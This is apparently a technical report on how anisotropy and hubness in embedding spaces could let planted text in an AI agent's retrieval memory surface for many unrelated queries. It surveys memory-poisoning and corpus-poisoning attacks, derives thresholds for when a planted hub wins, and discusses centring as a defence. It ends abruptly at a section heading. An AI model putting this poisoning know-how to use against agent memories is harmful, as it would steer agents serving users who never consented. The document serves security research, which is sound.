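# Embedding anisotropy and the exploitability of retrieval-based agent memory

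## What are anisotropy and hubs, and how does agent memory retrieve?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as email, a browser or a code editor. The model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so many agents keep a long-term memory, which is a database of notes from earlier sessions. When a new request arrives, the system adds a few of these notes to the model's input. Most such systems choose the notes by comparing embeddings. An embedding is a vector of several hundred or a few thousand numbers that represents a piece of text. A neural network called an encoder produces one for each note and one for the new request, and the database returns the notes whose embeddings are closest to the request's.

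Two irregularities in embeddings affect the safety of this arrangement. One is anisotropy, in which vectors are spread unevenly across directions, so that even unrelated texts have vectors pointing roughly the same way. The other is hubness, in which a few entries are among the nearest neighbours of far more queries than they should be. Researchers described both well before agents had memories, mainly as problems for search quality. They become a security concern when an outsider can add text to the memory. If that text acted as a hub, the agent would repeatedly retrieve it for queries on unrelated subjects.

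### From message to prompt

Mem0, for example, is a widely used memory layer that sits between an application and its language model. Suppose a user tells a booking agent "I prefer aisle seats". The application passes the message to Mem0, which looks up related memories to avoid storing the same fact twice. A language model then extracts whatever seems worth keeping and rewrites it as "User prefers aisle seats". After removing duplicates, Mem0 computes the embedding and writes the text to an ordinary database and the vector to a vector database. In an example configuration from MongoDB, a database company, the encoder is OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and each vector has 1,536 numbers.

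Some weeks later the user wants a flight to Lisbon. Before the model sees this request, the application performs top-k retrieval. The encoder embeds the request, and the database scores the stored vectors against it and returns the top k entries. The application then puts some or all of those entries into the prompt. A planted entry can influence the agent only once it is in the prompt. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for attacks on agent memory, places the retrieved text directly before the task request, so the agent reads them together.

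In Mem0's original design, described by Chhikara, Khant and colleagues in *Mem0* (2025), a language model compared each new fact with the ten most similar stored ones and chose whether to add it, update an old entry, delete a contradicted one or do nothing. *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (Mem0, 2026) describes the replacement, a single step that only adds facts, adopted on the grounds that overwriting had been destroying useful information. If a user moves from New York to San Francisco, the memory now keeps both facts. The security drawback is that later facts no longer automatically displace a planted one, which stays until the application explicitly updates or deletes it.

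The ranking score also changed, from pure cosine similarity (defined below) to a combination of vector similarity, keyword matches, and matches on named people, places and things. In the open-source version, according to the Mem0 migration guide, only entries found by vector search are candidates, and the other two signals reorder them. An entry's position in the embedding space therefore still determines whether it becomes a candidate, but an entry favoured only by its position gets no help from the other signals. On Mem0's hosted platform, a shared name can pull in an entry whose text is not a close match.

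Mem0 tested two encoders on LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long chat histories, and counted how often the retrieved entries included evidence from every conversation turn needed for the answer. The figures rose from 78.7% and 80.4% with ten entries to 96.5% and 97.1% with fifty. Developers therefore have a good reason to choose a large k, the number of entries retrieved, but at k = 50 a planted entry is retrieved if it ranks anywhere in the top fifty.

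Among other memory systems, A-MEM links notes to one another, Graphiti builds a graph of entities, and Letta manages a hierarchy of stores. In *MemPoison*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) find that such systems nonetheless share a pipeline in which they extract information, store it, and retrieve it by semantic similarity. They also stress that a language model selects and rewrites what goes into the store, a complication that researchers studying older document-search systems could ignore. The stored vector therefore represents the rewritten sentence, which an outsider controls only indirectly.

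### Cosine and dot product

Retrieval systems mostly score an entry in one of two ways. Write $q$ for the query's vector, $d$ for the entry's and $\theta$ for the angle between them. Then

$$q\cdot d=\sum_i q_i d_i=\|q\|\,\|d\|\cos\theta,\qquad \cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\|q\|\,\|d\|}.$$

The left-hand score is the dot product and the right-hand score is cosine similarity, which runs from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (a right angle) to 1 (the same direction). An entry's length can change its rank by dot product, but the query's length can't, because it multiplies every entry's score by the same factor. For a query at (1, 0), entry A at (0.9, 0.1) has a higher cosine similarity than entry B at (2, 2), 0.99 to 0.71, because A points in almost the same direction as the query. B has the higher dot product, 2 to 0.9, only because it is longer. Cosine similarity divides out length, so the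 two scores are identical if an encoder only produces vectors of length 1.

*On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) links the high vulnerability of Contriever, an older encoder, to its dot-product scoring, which lets planted documents gain rank through inflated vector length. Such an attack might be mistaken for one that exploits anisotropy, even though it depends little on the vectors' directions.

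### Measuring anisotropy

Anisotropy is usually measured by averaging the cosine similarity between the embeddings of many random pairs of texts. The average is about 0 if the vectors are spread evenly over all directions, and the closer it is to 1, the narrower the cone that contains them.

The average has a neat geometric meaning. Scale $N$ embeddings to length 1, call them $u_1,\dots,u_N$, and let $m$ be their mean. Expanding the square of its length gives

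$$\|m\|^2=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}u_i\cdot u_j=\frac1N+\left(1-\frac1N\right)\bar c,$$

where $\bar c$ is the mean cosine over all pairs of different vectors. The $1/N$ comes from each vector's cosine of 1 with itself. For a store of any size it is negligible, so the mean pairwise cosine is, near enough, the squared length of the mean unit vector. A mean cosine of 0.6 corresponds to a mean vector about 0.77 long. What the measure picks up, then, is how far the whole cloud of unit vectors sits from the origin. It is blind to the cloud's shape.

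Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, consider this disqualifying. In the strict sense, they argue, a distribution is isotropic when its variance is equal in every direction, and where its centre lies is irrelevant. Their own measure is spectral, meaning that it looks only at how variance divides among directions. It rotates the cloud onto its principal axes (the perpendicular directions of greatest spread), reads off the variances $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ along those axes, and compares them with a perfectly even split. The published formula passes through several normalisations, but it simplifies to

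$$\text{IsoScore}=\frac{P-1}{n-1},\qquad P=\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

Here $P$ is an effective count of the dimensions in use. The score is 0 when all the variance lies along one axis ($P=1$) and 1 when it is spread equally over all $n$ axes ($P=n$). A cloud whose variance is spread equally over five of nine dimensions scores 0.5.

Mean cosine and IsoScore can give opposite results. One test case in *IsoScore* is a two-dimensional cloud centred on the origin, with 75 times as much variance along one axis as along the other. Its points lie on both sides of the centre, so the cosines cancel and average about 0, which makes the cloud perfectly isotropic by mean cosine, but its IsoScore is 0.03. When a perfectly round cloud is moved far from the origin, its mean cosine approaches 1 while its IsoScore stays at 1. Subtracting the mean vector from every embedding, the simplest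 isotropy correction, brings the mean cosine down to roughly zero and leaves the IsoScore unchanged.

The mean cosine still matters for retrieval because cosine similarity measures angles from the origin, so the position of the centre affects every score. Li and colleagues keep both properties, calling the spread of directions angular uniformity and the even use of dimensions variance uniformity. In papers on attacks, "anisotropic" without further detail usually means that the space has a high mean cosine.

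A high mean cosine also makes fixed cutoffs less effective. By default, the current open-source Mem0 discards results that score below 0.1. Installations without the optional keyword and entity components search by vector similarity alone. In that case, with an encoder whose random pairs average 0.6, the cutoff would presumably remove almost nothing. However, adding the same amount to every cosine does not change the order of results, so crowding alone does not establish that any particular entry will rank first.

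### Is the cone inherent to transformers?

Two papers brought the idea of a narrow cone into the discussion of language models in 2019. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) sampled word representations from each layer of BERT, ELMo and GPT-2. In almost every layer, the average cosine between random words was well above zero. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 through the middle layers, then rose until two random words had nearly the same direction in the last layer. *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2019) found the same crowding in the table of word vectors that a text-generating model learns, and proposed a cause. Each training step moves the correct next word's vector towards the current context and all the other words' vectors away from it. Most words are rare, so their vectors are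 almost always pushed away, in largely the same directions, and drift together.

Rare words can't fully explain anisotropy, because models without them are anisotropic too. In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) checked models that read characters or bytes instead of words, and all of them were clearly anisotropic in at least one layer. Transformers trained on speech were also anisotropic, with a mean cosine of at least 0.2 in every layer of every model. They trace the effect to self-attention, the operation by which a transformer weighs each part of its input against the others. Training favours sharp attention patterns, which are easier to produce when the underlying vectors share a drift.

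However, their data don't fully support their title. One of their vision transformers, MiT, was close to isotropic, and another had a low mean cosine in all its layers. Crowding also occurs outside transformers. *Lost in State Space* (2026) examines Mamba, a language model with a different architecture, and reports a mean cosine of 0.9999 among the final internal states for ten unrelated sentences. Averaging the model's outputs over each sentence instead gave a mean cosine of 0.453. Ten sentences is a tiny sample, but a gap that wide suggests that the choice of vector can matter as much as the choice of model.

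More recent work looks for causes in the details of training. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) summarises work which found that word vectors are nearly isotropic around their own centre, that they appear to form a cone because they share a common shift, and that Adam, the standard training algorithm, causes this shift. Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, argue instead that training amplifies a few directions in which language already varies. They also warn against treating anisotropy as simply a defect, since concentration in a few directions may be a useful form of compression.

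Most of these measurements concern the inner workings of general language models. An agent's memory uses an encoder trained for retrieval, and there is no reason to assume the same figures apply to it. Anisotropy varies widely even among general models. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compares six large ones and finds GPT-OSS-120B about 60 times as anisotropic as the next most anisotropic. For security, the width of the cone in the memory store's encoder matters more than the cone's origin.

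### Counting hubs

Anisotropy describes the whole cloud of embeddings, while hubness concerns individual entries. *Hubs in Space* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2010) defines the k-occurrence of a point as the number of other points in the data set that have it among their k nearest neighbours. In a memory store the searches come from outside, so the natural version is $N_k(x)$, the number of queries for which entry $x$ is in the top k.

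For example, a store with five entries that returns two entries per query gives 20 results over ten queries, so each entry appears four times on average. Queries 1 to 3 are about travel, 4 and 5 about a database, 6 and 7 about food, 8 and 9 about family, and query 10 is about catering for the database project's launch party.

| Entry | Queries that retrieve it | k-occurrence | k-occurrence in a more even store |
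|---|---|---|---|
| User prefers aisle seats | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Project decision: use Postgres | 4, 5, 10 | 3 | 5 |
| User is allergic to peanuts | 6, 7, 10 | 3 | 4 |
| User's sister lives in Lisbon | 8, 9 | 2 | 3 |
| User asked for help with a question | 1 to 9 | 9 | 4 |

The last entry is a natural hub, meaning that nobody planted it. It takes up half of what the agent retrieves in nine out of ten searches, even though it is never useful.

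To put one number on the whole store, researchers usually take the skewness of the k-occurrences,

$$S=\frac{\frac1n\sum_x\left(N_k(x)-\mu\right)^3}{\sigma^3},$$

where $n$ is the number of entries and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the counts. Cubing keeps the sign of each deviation and exaggerates the large ones, so a few very popular entries push the result up. The even store has a skewness of 0 and the store with the hub 1.41. That is nearly as high as five entries can go, since the ceiling for $n$ values is $(n-2)/\sqrt{n-1}$, here 1.5. The ceiling rises with the size of the store, which is a reason for care when comparing skewness between a small memory and a large one.

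*MINER* (2026), a paper on image search, runs 8,231 text queries against 3,248 images with k = 10, so a perfectly balanced collection would show each image about 25 times. The most popular image appeared 212 times, 1.6% of the images never appeared, and skewness was 2.35. After a correction to the scores, skewness fell to 1.80, but the top image still appeared 182 times. That count matters to anyone worried about an attacker, because a store's overall skewness can fall while its worst entry hardly changes. *GICDM* (2026) describes two measures that look at the extremes directly: the average k-occurrence of the most popular 1% of points relative to the overall average, and the share of points that never appear as a neighbour.

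All these numbers depend on the sample of queries. An entry can be a hub for one user's requests and never be retrieved for another's, so a developer who counts k-occurrences with unrepresentative queries will miss the hub.

### Three goals for a planted entry

K-occurrence also helps distinguish two goals an attacker might have. A universal hub is an entry planted to be retrieved for queries on any subject, so its k-occurrence should approach the total number of queries. A concept-specific hub should be retrieved for most queries on one subject, such as medication or payments, and for few others. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024) studies both types in image and audio search. It also provides a baseline for them, which is the number of queries that retrieve the most popular natural hub in the same collection.

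Single-query poisoning is much narrower, since the attacker knows or guesses one query and plants an entry for it. MINJA, an earlier attack on agent memory, is of this type because, according to Wang and colleagues, it needs a separate poisoned text for each target question. Their own attack is designed so that an entry is retrieved whenever a query contains a certain trigger phrase, and only then. This makes it most similar to the concept-specific hub, with the phrase in place of the subject.

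Single-query poisoning does not require any flaw in the embedding geometry. Encoders are designed to rank a text highly for a query it closely resembles, and this would happen even in a perfectly isotropic space. A universal hub, however, must be close to requests about flights, peanuts and databases all at once, which requires a source of similarity other than meaning. Crowded directions in the embedding space are a plausible source.

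### What "systematically exploitable" would require

Showing that anisotropy makes agent memory systematically exploitable would require an attack to succeed on encoders from different families, on memory stores of different size and content, and on queries not used to prepare the planted entry.

The attack's success would also have to be traceable to the geometry, which is harder to show. Success should rise with measured anisotropy or natural hubness across encoders. But encoders also differ in training data, size and scoring rule, so a correlation across a handful of them is only suggestive. Better evidence would come from changing the geometry and nothing else, such as by centring the vectors of one store and rerunning the attack. If the attack then fails, even against an adaptive attacker who knows about the centring, it depended on the geometry. Single-query poisoning can serve as a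 control. If it works just as well after centring, the store is still vulnerable to poisoning, but that vulnerability doesn't depend on the geometry that centring corrected.

The stage at which an experiment measures success also matters. Yang and colleagues record separately whether poisoned content enters the memory, whether a later search retrieves it, and whether the agent then acts on it. Anisotropy most directly affects retrieval. A planted entry can fail because the extraction step dropped it or the agent ignored it, and it can succeed because its text was persuasive once retrieved. We can therefore infer little about the vectors from the success rate for the agent's final behaviour unless we also know the retrieval rate.

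## Why would an anisotropic embedding space produce hubs?

Crowding produces hubs when it raises some entries' scores more than others', because those entries then rank higher for every query. If it raised every score equally, the ranking would not change. Early work on which entries benefit mostly concerned points compared by straight-line (Euclidean) distance.

### Central points

Radovanović and colleagues generated 10,000 random points in 3, 20 and 100 dimensions and counted their k-occurrences with k = 5. They drew every coordinate from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1 in one version and from a normal distribution with mean 0 in the other.

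| Dimensions | Skewness of k-occurrence, uniform points | Skewness, normal points | Rank correlation of k-occurrence with distance from the mean, normal points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.12 | −0.05 |
| 20 | 1.54 | 2.06 | −0.88 |
| 100 | 5.45 | 19.21 | −0.87 |

In three dimensions there are almost no hubs, and a point's position has little effect on how often it is among other points' nearest neighbors. Hubs appear by 20 dimensions, and they are the points nearest the mean.

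The advantage of a central point is easy to derive. For a random query $q$ from a distribution with mean $c$, the average squared distance to a fixed entry $x$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x-q\|^2=\|x-c\|^2+\mathbb{E}\,\|q-c\|^2.$$

The last term is the same for every entry, so the entries nearest the mean are, on average, nearest to the queries. This holds for any distribution, as Hara, Suzuki and colleagues (2016) point out in *Flattening the Density Gradient for Eliminating Spatial Centrality to Reduce Hubness*.

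Points near the mean are closer on average to all other points even in three dimensions, but higher dimensions amplify this advantage. Normally distributed points in $d$ dimensions lie about $\sqrt d$ from the mean, and the standard deviation of that distance stays near 0.7 however large $d$ becomes. Radovanović and colleagues compare a point at the typical distance with one two standard deviations closer to the mean. They prove that, once $d$ is large enough, the gap between the two points' average distances to everything else widens as $d$ grows. Meanwhile, all distances become more alike in relative terms, so a small difference in distance decides more rankings. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) notes that a hub can be the closest neighbour of many points and still be quite far from all of them.

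When Radovanović and colleagues repeated the experiment with cosine similarity, they again found hubs among the uniform points, but none among the normal ones, even in 100 dimensions. The uniform points have coordinates between 0 and 1, so their vectors all point into the same corner of the space, and random pairs have a mean cosine of about 0.75. The normal points surround the origin, their mean cosine is 0, and no direction is more central than any other. The experiment wasn't designed to test anisotropy, and the two distributions differ in more than their means, but it does show that high dimension alone doesn't produce hubs under cosine similarity.

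For the dot product, Suzuki, Hara and colleagues (2013), in *Centering Similarity Measures to Reduce Hubs*, give a short proof that the mean is responsible. Let $\mu$ be the mean of the queries, and let $h$ and $l$ be two entries, with $h$ more similar to $\mu$. Averaged over queries, the lead of $h$ over $l$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,h\cdot q-l\cdot q\,]=(h-l)\cdot\mu>0.$$

If the differences are spread symmetrically around a positive average, $h$ wins most searches. Without that symmetry, a few large differences could make the average positive even if $h$ loses most searches. Centring brings $\mu$ close to zero, which removes $h$'s average lead.

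Suzuki and colleagues then generated 1,000 vectors of length 1 in ten clusters to test whether the overall mean still matters when data come in groups. The vectors most similar to the overall mean were still hubs, and they were often near neighbours of vectors in other clusters. On average, only 22.7% of a vector's ten nearest neighbours came from its own cluster. Centring raised this to 31.6%, and afterwards no vector was a neighbour of more than 33 others. But the clusters were hardly separate. Under the procedure that Suzuki and colleagues describe, the cosine between any two cluster directions works out at 0.97, so the data formed a single narrow cone with only slight clustering.

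In collections with more distinct groups, similarity to the overall mean may no longer explain which documents become hubs. In *Localized Centering* (2015), Hara, Suzuki and colleagues simulated documents as sparse lists of word weights. Centring cut the skewness of the k-occurrences from 4.45 to 0.27 for 2,000 documents in 4,000 dimensions, but only from 5.88 to 5.82 for 10,000 documents in 500 dimensions. In the second collection, k-occurrence correlated strongly with a document's similarity to the mean of its 20 nearest neighbours (0.77) and only weakly with its similarity to the overall mean (0.18). Since centring brings the average similarity in a collection to zero and these hubs remained, anisotropy in the mean-cosine sense can't be necessary for natural hubs.

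### Dimension or density?

Radovanović and colleagues present hubs as an aspect of the "curse of dimensionality", the difficulties that arise in high-dimensional spaces. Low and colleagues disputed this in 2013. *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023) summarises their view as being that dimension itself produces little hubness, and that the cause is a steep density gradient, where points become more crowded in some direction. A point in a sparse region then tends to find its nearest neighbours on the crowded side.

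Boundaries have the same effect. When points are spread uniformly through a cube, there are none outside it, so a point beside a wall can only have neighbours further in. *GICDM* describes boundaries as forcing neighbours inward, more strongly as dimension increases. This would explain why even uniform points developed hubs in the 2010 experiment.

The 2016 paper by Hara and colleagues, including Radovanović, treats both conditions as necessary, which would leave little to dispute. On a line, a point can be the nearest neighbour of at most two others, however steep the gradient. The limit is 5 in two dimensions and 11 in three, and it rises exponentially after that. The dimension therefore limits how popular a point can get, while the gradient determines which points are popular.

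Hubness is more closely related to the data's intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many dimensions the data occupy, than to the number of coordinates in each vector. Across 50 real data sets, Radovanović and colleagues found that skewness, their measure of hubness, had a correlation of 0.80 with intrinsic dimension and 0.62 with the number of coordinates. One set of 2,000 film reviews had 11,885 coordinates but an intrinsic dimension of about 55. Embeddings with 1,536 coordinates may similarly have a much lower intrinsic dimension.

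In *Hubs and Hyperspheres*, Trosten, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) describe a space without hubs as one whose points are uniformly distributed on a sphere. They prove that such a distribution has a mean of zero and no density gradient in any direction along the surface. The surface also has no edge, so no position is more central than another. Many encoders scale vectors to length 1, which places them on a sphere but doesn't guarantee uniformity, because they can still crowd onto one side.

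However, a memory store can't be perfectly uniform and remain useful. Notes about the same subject should be close together, and every such group creates a density gradient. Similarly, in image classification, Trosten and colleagues point out that spreading the images evenly without any other constraint would destroy the classes, so they balance uniformity against keeping similar images together. Some local hubs seem unavoidable with an encoder that recognises subjects.

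In the most recent simulations, reported in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, Lopez Fune (2026) drew 500 points from each of seven distributions in 2 to 10,000 dimensions. The k-occurrences became more unequal as the dimension rose, and Lopez Fune concludes that hubness arises whatever the distribution. That goes too far for cosine similarity, since the normally distributed points of 2010 had no hubs. Lopez Fune also deliberately left out the anisotropy and subject structure of real embeddings. The finding about the spread of scores is more useful here. After Lopez Fune standardised the data (gave each coordinate a mean of 0 and equal variance), the cosines between random vectors centred on 0, and their standard deviation fell roughly as one over the square root of the dimension.

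### A simplified model of crowding

None of this theory shows how much anisotropy an attacker would need. The model below, which is this report's own and not a published result, gives a rough answer. Its numbers are illustrative and do not describe any particular encoder.

Scale all vectors to length 1. A query has component $a$ along the shared mean direction, and an ordinary entry has component $b$. What is left of each vector points in some other direction. If the two texts are unrelated, the leftover parts agree only by chance, and the cosine score is

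$$s=ab+\sqrt{1-a^2}\,\sqrt{1-b^2}\;\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt D$. Here $D$ is the effective number of dimensions that the leftover parts use. It is the same quantity as $P$ in the formula for IsoScore, calculated after removing the mean direction. The average score between unrelated texts is $ab$, or $a^2$ if queries and entries crowd equally, so $a^2$ is the mean cosine.

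If $b$ is identical for all entries, the term $ab$ has no effect on the ranking, however large it is. A store could therefore have a mean cosine of 0.9 and no natural hubs. This means anisotropy is not sufficient for natural hubs, and the simulated documents showed that it is not necessary either.

An entry whose $b$ exceeds the others' by $\Delta$ gains $a\Delta$ in similarity to every query. In a store of 1,000 entries that returns ten per query, with $a=0.6$ and $D=100$, each entry appears in the results for 1% of unrelated queries if every entry has $b=0.6$. An entry with $b=0.7$ appears for about 6%, which makes it a mild natural hub. The extra 0.1 would gain it nothing if $a$ were zero. The mean cosine therefore determines how much an entry gains from a higher $b$, but an entry can have this advantage only if $b$ varies across the store.

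These two quantities can move in opposite directions. *CASE* (2025), a paper on comparing sentences under a stated condition, reports each embedding's cosine with the mean vector, which is $b$ in the model. Subtracting another vector from the embeddings as a correction lowered the average $b$ but made it vary more from one sentence to the next. A more anisotropic space can therefore have entries that differ less in centrality, so a developer can't infer the number of natural hubs from the mean cosine.

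### How much crowding does a planted hub need?

An attacker can plant an entry near the centre instead of waiting for an ordinary one to lie there. In this model, the best position for a universal hub is exactly on the mean direction, where $b=1$. A vector there scores $a$ against every query, with no random part. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* uses essentially the same point, the mean of a sample of query embeddings, as the target for its planted images and sounds.

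To appear in the results, it must beat the $k$th best of $N$ ordinary entries. If the random parts are normally distributed, that entry lies about $z$ standard deviations above the average, where $z$ is the normal quantile at $1-k/N$. With $a=b$, the planted vector succeeds when

$$a>a^2+(1-a^2)\frac{z}{\sqrt D}.$$

Subtracting $a^2$ and dividing both sides by $(1-a)(1+a)$ leaves

$$\frac{a}{1+a}>\frac{z}{\sqrt D}.$$

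With $D=100$, the requirements are as follows.

| Entries in the store ($N$) | Entries returned ($k$) | $z$ | $a$ must exceed | Equivalent mean cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 | 3.72 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 100,000 | 50 | 3.29 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2.33 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 1.64 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

For instance, at $a=0.6$ the planted vector scores 0.60 against every query, while unrelated entries average 0.36 with a standard deviation of 0.064. The tenth best of 1,000 such entries scores about 0.51, so the planted vector easily makes the top ten. The tenth best of 100,000 scores 0.598, so it only just does. In an isotropic space the planted vector would score 0, and thousands of entries would score higher by chance.

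Small stores are more exposed in this model because a larger store is more likely to contain an entry that scores high by chance. A personal agent's memory may well be small. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) proves by a different route that central vectors can still become hubs under cosine similarity. Its sufficient condition for this also becomes harder to meet as the database grows, in proportion to the logarithm of the database's size.

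Natural hubs showed the opposite trend in a 2015 paper by Hara and colleagues. In samples of 100 to 4,000 documents from four real collections, the skewness of the k-occurrences rose with sample size in all four. Natural hubs in large collections come mostly from local crowding, and a larger sample fills in more local groups. A universal hub planted at the overall mean doesn't benefit from this crowding and faces more competitors as the sample grows. If the model is right, a test for natural hubs could therefore find no problem in a small store, even though a small store is the easier target.

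The role of $D$ is less intuitive. More effective dimensions reduce the spread of chance scores, which lowers the bar for the planted vector. At $D=400$ the first row of the table would need a mean cosine of only 0.05. Below about $D=55$ the attack on that store is impossible, since $a/(1+a)$ can never exceed one half. So the two kinds of anisotropy from the previous section pull in opposite directions here. A mean far from the origin helps a universal hub, while variance concentrated in a few directions hinders it, at least for a vector placed on the mean. A correction that evened out the variance and left the mean where it was could make matters worse. (Whitening, which a later section examines, changes both.)

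### Subjects have means of their own

Centring removes the shared component. The average query then has almost no preferred direction, so no single vector can score well against queries in general, and the universal hub disappears. But the queries about any one subject still have something in common. Write the embedding of a query about subject $s$ as

$$q=\mu+\delta_s+r,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of all queries, $\delta_s$ is what sets this subject apart and $r$ is particular to the query. Subtracting $\mu$ leaves $\delta_s+r$. The queries about medication, say, still crowd around a mean of their own, and the earlier argument applies again with $\delta_s$ as the shared direction.

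Suppose a centred store holds 100,000 entries, of which 1,000 concern medication, with $D=100$ and $k=10$ as before. Consider a vector that points in the mean direction of the medication queries. The 1,000 medication entries are also partly aligned with those queries, while the other 99,000 are similar to them only by chance. Against both groups, the vector reaches the top ten for medication queries when the mean cosine within the subject, measured after centring, exceeds about 0.13. Encoders are trained to give related texts higher cosines than unrelated ones, so many subjects should pass this threshold. The same vector would score near zero for queries about flights. The model thus predicts that centring prevents universal hubs but leaves concept-specific ones in place.

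*Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* supports part of this. It notes that when data fall into several clusters, the overall mean may lie outside all of them, which weakens hubs placed there. But it also notes that the condition for a hub is easier to satisfy within a cluster, because there are fewer vectors.

*When Global Gating Is Enough* (2026) reports evidence against the prediction. It searched directly for vectors, whether or not any text could produce them, that ranked highly for a single subject while staying below a ceiling on their retrieval rate for queries in general, and found none. The general rate rose and fell with the rate for the target subject. The paper attributes this to the narrow cone, because in a crowded space a vector close to one subject is close to everything. That is plausible for an uncentred store, and it would mean that centring makes possible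 the concept-specific hubs that the cone had ruled out.

In the simplified model, however, a vector can lean towards one subject just far enough to be retrieved for it and not for others, even without centring, provided the subject has a distinct mean. The paper's own results also don't fit the cone explanation well, because checking for hubs subject by subject added almost nothing to a general check on any of five encoders, regardless of how anisotropic they were. Perhaps the subjects in those tests overlapped too much to have distinct means, or real subjects are less compact than the model assumes. A failed search can't prove that no such vector exists, but it is a reason to treat the survival of concept-specific hubs as a hypothesis until the experiments on planted entries test it.

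### Where the model could go wrong

The thresholds depend heavily on the assumption that chance scores are normally distributed. In a store of 100,000, the outcome depends on the top 0.01% of unrelated entries, where real data are least likely to follow a normal curve. If unusually high chance scores were common enough to put the tenth-best entry five standard deviations above the average, the planted vector could not win at any value of $a$ with $D=100$. The results for small stores are less sensitive to this assumption because they depend on the top 1%.

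Queries and entries may also have different means. A query is often a short question or instruction, while an entry is a statement such as "User prefers aisle seats". When $a$ and $b$ differ, the condition for a planted vector on the queries' mean direction becomes

$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{1-a^2}}\,\sqrt{\frac{1-b}{1+b}}>\frac{z}{\sqrt D}.$$

If the queries crowd in one direction ($a=0.5$) and the entries have no component in that direction ($b=0$), the left side is 0.58 and the attack works even in the larger store, where the right side is 0.37. The mean cosine between queries and entries is still zero. If the values are reversed, the left side is zero and the attack fails. In this model, the attack therefore depends on the anisotropy of the queries, and a developer who measured only the stored entries could wrongly conclude that the attack would work or that it would fail. Older theory is not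 much help here. *A Fast and Easy Regression Technique for k-NN Classification* (2018) restates a proof that central entries keep their advantage when queries and entries have different variances, but only when both sets have a mean of zero.

The model also leaves out the entries that are relevant to the query, which score well above chance and take some of the $k$ places. If relevant entries take three of ten places in a store of 1,000, the required mean cosine rises only from 0.09 to 0.11. But if a user has twenty notes about a trip to Lisbon and asks about the trip, those notes may take all ten places. A universal hub should therefore do best on queries for which the memory holds few relevant entries, and a larger $k$ leaves more places for it on other queries.

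The most serious doubt is whether any text can produce the ideal vector. An encoder maps texts to only certain parts of the sphere, so the average of many embeddings may not be near the embedding of anything a person or program could write. This is more likely in high dimensions, because Radovanović and colleagues found that almost no points lie close to the centre of a high-dimensional cloud. When $a=0.6$, $D=100$ and each query returns ten entries, a planted text needs a cosine of about 0.85 with the mean direction to be returned for half of all unrelated queries in the store of 1,000. It needs 0.997 in the store of 100,000.

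## Can one planted text win many unrelated searches?

The best evidence on whether real text can get close enough to the mean direction to act as a hub comes from experiments on document search. Researchers plant passages in a public collection, run queries that weren't used to prepare them, and count the queries for which at least one planted passage reaches the top k. If they plant one passage, this success rate is its k-occurrence divided by the number of queries, but if they plant fifty, the rate can be high even when no single passage reaches the top k for many queries. A success rate therefore means little unless the number of planted passages is also reported.

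### The first tests

Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, tried to make a few planted passages appear in the results for as many queries as possible. Their attacker has a copy of the encoder and a sample of typical queries. They attacked five encoders on two collections, Natural Questions (2.7 million Wikipedia passages) and MS MARCO (8.8 million web passages with real search queries). They counted a success when a planted passage reached the top twenty results.

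With Contriever as the encoder, one planted passage succeeded for 84% of the test queries on Natural Questions and 75% on MS MARCO. On the other four encoders, one passage succeeded for at most 2.4%. Fifty passages succeeded for between 19% and 81% of Natural Questions queries on those four, and 500 passages succeeded for at least half on all five. The attack had a success rate of zero against keyword search.

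Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, largely confirmed these numbers. The one large exception was Contriever-MS, a version of Contriever further trained on MS MARCO, where a single passage reached 48% of Natural Questions queries, compared with 0.5% in the original paper. Li et al. suspect the 0.5% is a typo. If they are right, the single-passage attack worked well on two of the five encoders, and those two are closely related.

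Contriever's weakness is probably due in part to the dot-product scoring described earlier, which can give long vectors higher scores. In an example from a later attack on Contriever-MS, a query about the horse of Hopalong Cassidy, a film cowboy, scores 2.36 against itself, the best genuine passage scores 1.97, and the planted passage scores 4.29. Under cosine similarity, no passage could score higher than the query's own text. But the scoring rule can't be the whole explanation, because the other three encoders in the 2023 tests also use the dot product, and a single planted passage had almost no success against them.

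These passages were mostly meaningless strings of words. When Zhong and colleagues required each one to carry a fixed sentence of misinformation, one passage reached 12% of queries on Contriever instead of 84%, and ten passages reached 60%. An attacker who wants to influence an agent needs the text to carry a message, so the lower figures are more relevant.

### Aiming at the average query

As the previous section showed, an entry's average dot product with a set of queries depends on those queries only through their mean, so an attacker can target thousands of queries at once by aiming at their mean. The two attacks described next both do this, one with images and sounds and the other with text. In the 2025 reproduction of the older attack, the same shortcut worked about as well as scoring against each query separately.

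A high average similarity doesn't guarantee that a passage will be retrieved often, however, because a vector that is fairly similar to every query may rank just below the top k each time. Attackers with several passages therefore group similar sample queries and craft one passage to match the mean of each group. Even if fifty such passages together cover most subjects, they are more like fifty hubs, each for a broad concept, than one universal hub.

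### An image that won 21,000 searches

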